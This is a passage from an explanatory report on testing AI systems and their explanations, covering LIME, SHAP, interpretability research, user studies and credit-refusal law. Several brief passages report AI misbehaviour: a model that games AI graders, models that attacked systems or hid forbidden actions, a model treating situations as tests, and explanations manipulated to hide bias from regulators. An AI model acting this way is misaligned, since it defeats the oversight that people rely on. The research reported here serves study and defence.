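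Lawyers are another example. Legal research companies use linked citations as a selling point, though their products don't always perform as advertised. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of legal tasks that gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Harvey presumably thinks its customers care about the result, or it wouldn't have helped design such a strict test.

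General users are starting to pay attention to reliability as well. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put the model's low tendency to hallucinate in the headline, alongside its narrow win over Claude Opus 5.5. This is only one headline, but a few years ago it would have been odd to advertise a model's willingness to say "I don't know".

### Fairer demonstrations

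The simplest improvement is for the buyer to supply the cases. Karpathy says he is "very unimpressed by demos", particularly those prepared just for him, and thinks interactive ones are a bit better. But people who try a system often ask trick questions, which can make it look worse than it is in ordinary use. A random sample of the buyer's own past cases, with known outcomes, is a better guide. A hospital could use last year's patients, and a law firm could use research questions that its lawyers have already answered.

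The 1979 test of MYCIN was a good early model because it used independently chosen cases and blind ratings. It also took a lot of specialists' time, which is why vendors and buyers rarely run tests like it.

Public tests have a similar selection problem, because developers can train models on the published questions. Testers can check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026, the average difference was only 0.2 points, so there was little sign that developers had gamed that test.

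The buyer should also decide how to score abstentions before the demonstration starts. If the presenter reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, the buyer can apply whatever penalty for wrong answers fits the work. With the lawyer's nine-point penalty, the guesser in the worked example would score 70 − 270 = −200, and the abstainer would still score 60. If the system cites sources, someone should open a random sample of the links during the demonstration and read the passages. Checking ten links takes a while, but Search Arena's voters, who judged citations by their number, tended to prefer answers with more of them even when the sources didn't support the claims.

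Presenters could also show some failures, which is often where a readable or grounded system has the most to offer. An engineer can point to the rule that caused a wrong decision and change it, or show that the search missed a document and add it. With an opaque model, the presenter can show that the answer was wrong but usually can't say why, or which other cases will go wrong for the same reason. Buyers should also ask how the system will handle changes, such as an updated policy or a new hospital record system.

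Some faults become obvious only after people have used a system for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback was negative. People reported that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. Mowshowitz thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one writer's informal collection of opinions, gathered within weeks of the release. A buyer can get better evidence from a trial on its own work, if somebody records the failures.

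## Testing whether explanations are true and useful

A company that sells a black-box model on the strength of its results has to test the model's answers. If the company also offers explanations, it has to test those too, because an explanation can be false even when the answer is right, and a true explanation can still mislead its reader. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can hardly be false. But the only way to find out whether a readable model helps a nurse or a loan officer make better decisions is to try it.

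Researchers often skip these tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that researchers claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of them and included a user study in only 11%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped at least moderately, and they may be right, but a plausible false explanation would also have seemed helpful.

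### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for explaining a black box that makes predictions from a table. LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it. Suppose a bank's black box gives an applicant a 10% risk of default. LIME makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of the application, with somewhat different debts, incomes and so on, and runs the black box on each. It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises

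Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black box's score for it, and w(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the real application. The formula g is usually a weighted sum, and its coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient for debt means that more debt raises the risk, at least for applicants close to this one.

The explanation depends heavily on what counts as close. Suppose the black box gives a 10% risk to anyone who owes less than $5,000 and 40% to everyone else, and this applicant owes $4,000. If LIME uses only debts within $500 of that, the risk never changes, so debt appears not to matter. If it uses debts within $3,000 and weights them equally, the best straight line rises by about seven percentage points per $1,000. Neither line shows that borrowing another $1,000 would quadruple the risk, which is what the applicant would most want to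 know.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The "members" are the columns of the table, and the "winnings" are the difference between this prediction and the average one. Suppose a second applicant has a low income and a large debt, and the black box would predict the following risks if it had only some of the facts:

| Facts available | Predicted risk |
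|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income only | 20% |
| Debt only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If income comes first, it adds 10 points. If it comes after debt, it adds 24, because it raises the risk from 16% to 40%. Debt adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Each column's Shapley value is its average over the two orders:

income = ½ × (10 + 24) = 17 points

debt = ½ × (6 + 20) = 13 points.

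Together they account for the 30 points between this applicant and the average. Shapley values always add up to the full difference. This can make an explanation look better checked than it is, because an invented split of 29 and 1 would also add up to 30. A table with 20 columns has about a million combinations of facts to consider, so programs usually estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

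### When columns are correlated

The 16% for "debt only" depends on how SHAP fills in the missing income. The black box can't run without an income, so SHAP tries many and averages the results. It can draw them at random from all applicants, or only from applicants with similar debts. The choice makes no difference if income and debt are unrelated, but in most real tables they are related, and the result changes.

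For example, a table might have two columns of blood pressure readings, from monitors that always agree. The model's risk score is the number of points by which the first reading exceeds the average, and the second reading isn't used. A patient's reading is 10 points above average on both monitors. If SHAP fills in missing readings at random, the second reading on its own doesn't help predict the score, so the first monitor gets all 10 points of credit and the second gets none. If SHAP fills them in from similar patients, the first reading can be inferred from the second, and each monitor gets 5 points.

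Both answers are defensible, because random filling credits the columns that the model's arithmetic uses, while filling from similar patients credits any column that carries the same information. But a reader who doesn't know which method produced the chart could easily draw a false conclusion. This could be serious in Rudin's reoffending example, where the model ignores race but uses inputs correlated with it. If race is a column in the table, filling from similar people could attribute part of a defendant's score to race.

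Random filling also has a drawback, because it tests the black box on patients who don't exist, such as one whose monitors read 180 and 90. The model learned nothing about such patients, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, but they still count towards the explanation.

### Early warnings

Researchers noticed problems with explanation methods fairly early. One common method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps can't have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

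Other researchers showed that a dishonest developer could manipulate a model's explanations. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a hypothetical developer who discovers that an income-prediction model is biased. Instead of fixing it, the developer trains it a little further so that its explanations change but its accuracy hardly does. A regulator who receives only the altered model can't detect the bias by comparing its explanations with the original ones. Slack and colleagues manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations in 2020. Both methods create unrealistic cases to test a model, so the researchers built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases.

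Honest engineers are more likely to run into disagreement between explanation methods, which routinely credit different columns for the same prediction. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 people had used methods that assign credit to inputs, and between them they named 16 techniques. Ten people cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice of method, while 18 cited ease of use or good documentation. Engineers can't settle a disagreement between two explanations by choosing the one that looks more sensible, so they need a test with a right answer.

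### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed such a test in September 2026. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its columns, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a black box on three-quarters of the rows.
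2. Explain it using only those rows, and turn the explanation into one curve per column. Two other methods, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), produce curves already. For LIME and SHAP, a program sorts each column's values into 20 groups and averages the credit in each group.
3. For each of the remaining rows, read the height of every curve and add the heights to a constant.
4. Compare the total with what the black box predicted.

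Apart from the constant, the procedure fits nothing. This matters because a flexible program could learn to compensate for a bad explanation, and would then get a good score that the explanation didn't deserve. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt predictions ÷ variance of the black box's predictions).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the black box's average scores 0.

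Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, four kinds of black box and 20 random splits of each dataset. The average scores were 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Shuffling the heights within each curve brought every method's score below zero, so the test responds to the content of the explanation. LIME scored low partly because it tends to shrink its coefficients, and stretching its curves to fit raised its score to 0.76.

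Whether SHAP or partial dependence did better depended on whether the columns were correlated. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the columns are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of this form. SHAP did very slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial datasets with independent columns. It did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where columns are correlated.

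They also checked how well the rebuilt models predicted the real outcomes. The scores are AUCs, as in the pneumonia study, so they can cover only the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
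| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

### Which side the result supports

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. A team that keeps the black box gets its extra accuracy, and the SHAP curves show nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model does. The extra accuracy is worth having, since the black box makes about a sixth fewer mistakes when ranking a "yes" case against a "no" case (8.3% of pairs, compared with 10% for the additive model).

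But the same figures can support Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. An R² of 0.80 leaves a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between columns, which separate curves can't show. So the explanation leaves out the part of the model that makes it better than an additive one. If asthma misleadingly lowered the predicted risk only for patients over 80, the curve for asthma might look harmless. The additive model couldn't contain that pattern, and a version with pairs of columns would display it.

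Selbæk and Hammer also say that correlation between columns, at levels typical of real tables, reduces the R² of their reconstructions by only 1–2%. This estimate comes from artificial data with mild correlation. On their real datasets, rescaling the curves to correct for correlation raised the score for partial dependence from 0.70 to 0.81, or about 15%, though it raised the score for SHAP only from 0.80 to 0.82. They had also removed one real dataset, on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages. They disclose this and concede that it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

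Their conclusion seems reasonable for someone who wants a general picture of a model and can accept some gaps. It's weaker for a doctor who has to justify one decision, because an average score doesn't show which patients have the bad explanations. An engineer can reduce this problem with little effort by having the program compare the black box's prediction for each new patient with the total from the curves, and warn the doctor when the two are far apart.

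### Quality scores that prefer damaged explanations

Software libraries offer dozens of scores for explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, along with their own, by damaging explanations on purpose and counting how often each score preferred the intact version. Random guessing would pick the intact version half the time. The first column below shows the average over three levels of added noise and one shuffling of the curves, and the second shows the result for shuffling alone.

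| Score | Preferred the intact explanation | Preferred it to a shuffled one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces groups of columns with their averages and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. It worked as well as the new test. Explanations score better on sparseness and complexity when they concentrate the credit on a few columns. Random noise tends to inflate the credit given to a few columns, so damaged explanations usually scored better on these two measures. Short explanations are easier to read, but a team that chose its explanations by sparseness would often choose a damaged one.

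The explanation software can also have bugs. The standard LIME library stores its coefficients for numerical predictions in two places, and the more obvious one has the signs reversed. During development, this reversed the direction of every explanation. Selbæk and Hammer now guard against it with a check that any team could add in a few minutes. They run LIME on a black box whose output is known to rise with one column, and check that the column's coefficient is positive.

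### Explaining large networks

A language model's inputs aren't labelled variables such as age or income, so researchers look for structure in its internal numbers. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes those numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers can test the description by putting it into the model in place of the original numbers. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) informally estimated that this usually left a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The features might still have been useful, but they left out a great deal.

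The leading laboratories have since become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had aimed for years to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now favours work that should help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

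Lindsey says a complete account of a network has proved difficult, but most of the reasons for seeking narrower explanations concern what safety work needs now. As models' written reasoning becomes less complete, people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. They need a reliable explanation of one incident, which is a smaller task than explaining the whole network.

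*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a language model's internal numbers into ordinary language. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn a set of these numbers into a written description and another copy to recover the numbers from the description. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the higher the reward. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test when its own text didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods.

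Lindsey's team needed to test the descriptions because the training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful or for making sense to people. In principle, a description's wording could carry information that a human reader would miss, much as the scores in a concept bottleneck can leak hidden signals. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

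In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Part of that evidence was a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image network were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata believes most neurons in much larger models are understandable too, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, a list of what each neuron does would only begin to explain how billions of them combine.

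*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined whether single neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to block harmful text is therefore probably better off training a classifier. Neurons were more valuable for tasks a classifier can't do. They helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model, and they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

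### The apartment experiments

An explanation can be completely true and still not help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple linear formula that used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula with all its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

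In the first experiment, 1,250 participants each considered 12 apartments. A fifth of the participants had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual one-bedrooms, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high.

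People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

The result was worse for the three-bathroom apartment, where people who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. In principle they could have spotted the mistake, since the $350,000 was on the screen. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results.

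The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave the two-fact formula and the eight-fact black box about the same weight. But those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. They had estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before seeing the model, so they had probably already noticed the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

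The most likely explanation is that the formula gave people too much to look at. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing what the model would predict, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model. The participants were members of the public, paid a flat $1.50 or $2.50 in the first three experiments. Someone who used the same formula every day would probably learn its weaknesses. But the study is good evidence that showing people a readable model isn't enough to make them notice its errors.

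### Accepting good and bad advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people whose AI assistant was about as accurate as they were. Together, they could in theory be more accurate than either alone, if people accepted the assistant's right answers and rejected its wrong ones. On three datasets, the assistant improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

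Explanations that only persuade people to accept more recommendations don't improve accuracy when the person and the assistant are equally accurate. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and explanations persuade the person to accept ten more recommendations out of every 100. If those ten are typical, eight are right and two are wrong. The person would have got about eight right without help, so accuracy stays about the same. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same blind acceptance would raise the person's accuracy. The earlier studies that found a benefit had all used an AI that outperformed people, which may explain the benefit. Those studies could not show whether the explanations were good or only persuasive.

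Professionals make similar mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft two popular tools that explain models with charts. The professionals used the tools to examine a model trained on US census data about income. The tools sometimes helped them find missing values, but more often the professionals misread the charts, and some couldn't say what a chart showed. They also became keener to deploy the model, even when something about it seemed wrong to them or the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense.

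A follow-up survey of around 200 machine-learning professionals found the same confusion. Many were willing to use the charts to help decide whether to release a model, even though they admitted they didn't understand the mathematics behind them. Kaur was particularly surprised that people invented stories to explain away oddities in the data. A graph that shows asthma protecting people is useful only if the reader treats it as a warning, but a reader who trusts the tool can nearly always think of a reason why it might be true.

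### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies with more encouraging results. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations improved people's performance on a simple task with AI support. Lage and colleagues found that explanations helped people verify a recommendation and work out whether changing the input would change it. Both studies used simplified tasks, so they show that explanations can help under good conditions but don't show how often they help at work.

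Lage's task also suggests that an explanation can help people reject bad advice if it gives them something they can check for themselves. A doctor who is told "the scan shows a fracture here" can look at that place on the scan, but a chart showing that age contributed 17 points gives the doctor nothing to look up, so the doctor can only choose whether to believe it.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on how much time people have and what they are trying to do. The researchers who found the asthma pattern were looking for faults and could examine one graph for as long as they liked. The OpenAI researchers who predicted their model's bracket mistakes spent about a day on each circuit. People in the apartment experiments were trying to price apartments, and looking for the model's faults was at best secondary. So far, explanations have a better record with engineers who study a model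 before release than with people who use it to make one decision after another.

A team that wants a black box can still benefit from training a readable model first. MIT Technology Review describes using the readable model as a debugging step to expose errors in the data. The team then corrects the data and trains the black box on it.

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems, and only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. They needed to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and they wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. An honest list of known failures, with contact details for an engineer or vendor, might help some of them more than SHAP and would cost far less.

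### Which tests to run, and for whom

The right test depends on what the reader has to do with the explanation.

| Reader | Task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find faults in the model or its data | Plant a fault, and see whether engineers find it sooner with the explanation |
| Doctor or loan officer | Follow good advice and reject bad advice | Compare how often people accept right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation |
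| Trainer or team leader | Describe the system to colleagues | Ask them to predict its answers to new cases, including some that it gets wrong |
| Auditor | Find out how the model treats real people | Change one fact at a time in real records, and compare the results with the explanation |

For doctors and loan officers, the important figure is the difference between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose people accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. The difference is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the explanations have made people more trusting but no better at judging the advice. If the figures with explanations were 85% and 30%, the explanations would be helping people tell right advice from wrong. The test has to include enough wrong advice to measure this, and a random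 sample from an accurate system may not. Asking people whether they liked the explanation is not a substitute. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the two-fact formula than in the eight-fact black box, but they followed both equally closely.

Auditors should insist on access to the model itself, because a developer can alter what the explanations show. They should also test it on realistic records, since a model built to deceive LIME behaves well only on artificial ones.

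Before testing a post hoc explanation on people, an engineer should check whether it is true of the model. Two checks are quick: checking the signs on a model with a known answer, and repeating the explanation on a randomised network. If the explanation barely changes when the network is random, further testing is pointless. Rebuilding the predictions takes longer, but a computer does nearly all the work. A team with a readable model can skip most of these checks and go straight to testing with readers.

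Tests on people usually cost more, though not always much more. The fees for the first three apartment experiments came to about $6,500 for 3,000 people. The researchers planned on roughly 250 people per group to reliably detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. A team whose readers are heart surgeons will never recruit that many, so it will have to run a smaller study that can detect only large effects. To improve its chances, it can ask readers to make their own estimate first or add a note when a case is unusual. Both changes helped people catch more of the model's errors in the later apartment experiments, and neither requires a better explanation.

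## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

A company can decide how good an explanation its own staff need. It has less choice about what it tells people it refuses credit, because US and EU law give them a right to reasons. The amount of engineering work needed to produce those reasons depends on the model.

### What a US refusal must include

US lenders have had to explain refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the requirement as a way to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to help applicants correct mistakes in their records or improve their chances next time.

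Under Regulation B and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

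The CFPB withdrew two circulars on this subject on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders against vague reasons. The circulars only interpreted the duty to give reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal does not affect the Act or the official commentary. Regulation B has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain. A 2026 rule removed its "effects test", which concerned practices that look neutral but harm some groups more than others, and left the notice requirements unchanged.

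### From a score to a letter

Suppose a lender uses an additive scorecard with four factors and approves anyone who scores at least 200 points. One applicant scores 150. To find the principal reasons, the lender calculates for each factor

shortfall = average points in a comparison group − applicant's points.

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable comparison groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants.

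| Factor | Applicant | Just passed (average) | All applicants (average) | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 58 | 80 | 8 | 30 |
| Card balances | 35 | 55 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 54 | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 35 | 38 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 228 | 52 | 78 |

The regulation lets the lender compare the applicant either with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces card balances and length of credit history, and the second produces payment history and card balances. Switching from the first method to the second moves payment history from last place to first, even though the scorecard and the applicant's record stay the same.

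Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes. That seems right for someone who hopes to qualify next time. Someone with excellent credit is a less useful comparison, since the applicant doesn't need credit that good to qualify.

The lender then has to put the factors into words. "Balances too high compared with card limits" gives the applicant much more information than "credit bureau data". An employee who knows the scorecard should check that each phrase matches what the factor measures, especially if a factor combines several columns.

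The lender must also keep records. Regulation B (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*) generally requires it to keep a consumer's application, the information it used and the reasons it gave for 25 months. An engineer should save the scorecard version and the comparison averages too, or nobody will be able to reproduce the reasons if the applicant complains.

### The same letter from a black box

An additive scorecard assigns separate points to each factor, so an auditor can check the reasons for a decision by subtraction. A black box has no such points, so engineers have to estimate how much each factor contributed.

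In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a relative of SHAP that fills in missing facts from a single reference applicant whom the bank would approve. Ten factors require 1,024 runs of the model, and Nair and colleagues consider even 20 factors manageable. On a purely additive model, the method gives the same answer as subtraction.

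Like SHAP, the method can test the model on combinations of values that no real person could have, so Nair and colleagues group related columns and replace them together. They tried this on simulated data with a neural network and a rule that refused anyone whose risk of default was above 25%. They compared one refused applicant, whose risk was 29.4%, with a reference applicant whose risk was 1.6%, well below the cutoff. With ten columns combined into five groups, the age of the refused applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference in risk, and credit inquiries for 36%.

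Factors that matter only in combination are harder to rank. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the 4 evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. This problem can occur in a model that includes terms for pairs of columns, but not in a purely additive one.

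| Step | Additive scorecard | Black box with post hoc explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Find each factor's contribution | One subtraction per factor | Many runs of the model, with a rule for sharing joint effects |
| Choose a comparison | A group's average points | One or more complete reference records |
| Handle related columns | Add their points together | Group them before the calculation |
| Check the reasons | Repeat the arithmetic | Test the explanation against the model |
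| Keep records | Scorecard and averages | Model, reference records and explanation settings |

The team that sets up the system does most of the extra work. Once the system is running, a computer can produce the reasons for each new refusal.

### How much the comparison matters

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the main reason for refusing an applicant changes with the comparison group. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first chosen at random and then chosen as the most similar according to the model. The main reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refused applicants.

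In the most extreme case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available card limit. These are the contributions to the applicant's extra risk, in log-odds:

| Factor | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card balances and limits | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
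| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random group was also using 53% of its card limits on average, so the applicant's card use didn't stand out. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they were using only 27% of their limits. Even then, the 1.14 doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance or a low limit, because the calculation treats them as one factor.

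Errors in the model mattered less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, the main reason changed for only about 7% of applicants. A lender that wants consistent letters should therefore choose its comparison group carefully and stick to it.

The random comparison also gave a strange second reason, because the applicant's credit history of more than 24 years appeared to count against them. Sudjianto and Burakov had built this into the data by making a short history favourable for people who used a lot of their credit. A lender would still have to state this reason if it was a principal one, because the CFPB requires the actual reasons even when applicants may not see why they matter.

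Nair and colleagues would avoid many such letters by requiring every credit model to meet basic expectations, for example that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. Their constrained neural network did slightly better on new cases than an unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787, though the data were simulated. They also object to models whose predictions jump at a cut-off, because two nearly identical applicants can then get different decisions. That objection applies to many traditional scorecards and to boosted trees.

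A decision can be unfair even when the reason given for it is accurate. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A bank could accurately give "rental history" as its reason for denying credit even if that history was a proxy for race.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people the data used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). To show people their data, a bank needs good records more than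 an interpretable model.

### The European court's ruling

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that meant.

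The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit decision must let the person understand and challenge it (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used and how (Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*). Giving them a complex formula is not enough. In the judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

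An engineer can produce that kind of explanation for any model by changing the application and running the model again. The statement "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" is then true of the model, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The engineer still has to choose changes a person could plausibly make and check that the altered application makes sense.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that some of the information was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, as Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The CJEU rejected a blanket exclusion, so a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming secrecy. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

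The ruling also matters to companies that only supply scores. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give lenders enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. Organisations that use these systems must assign people to oversee them and generally keep the logs for at least six months.

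The Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in credit it will overlap with the GDPR.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. The documentation and logging duties apply to both readable and opaque systems, so choosing a scorecard won't remove them, although a scorecard should be easier to document.

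### Aviation

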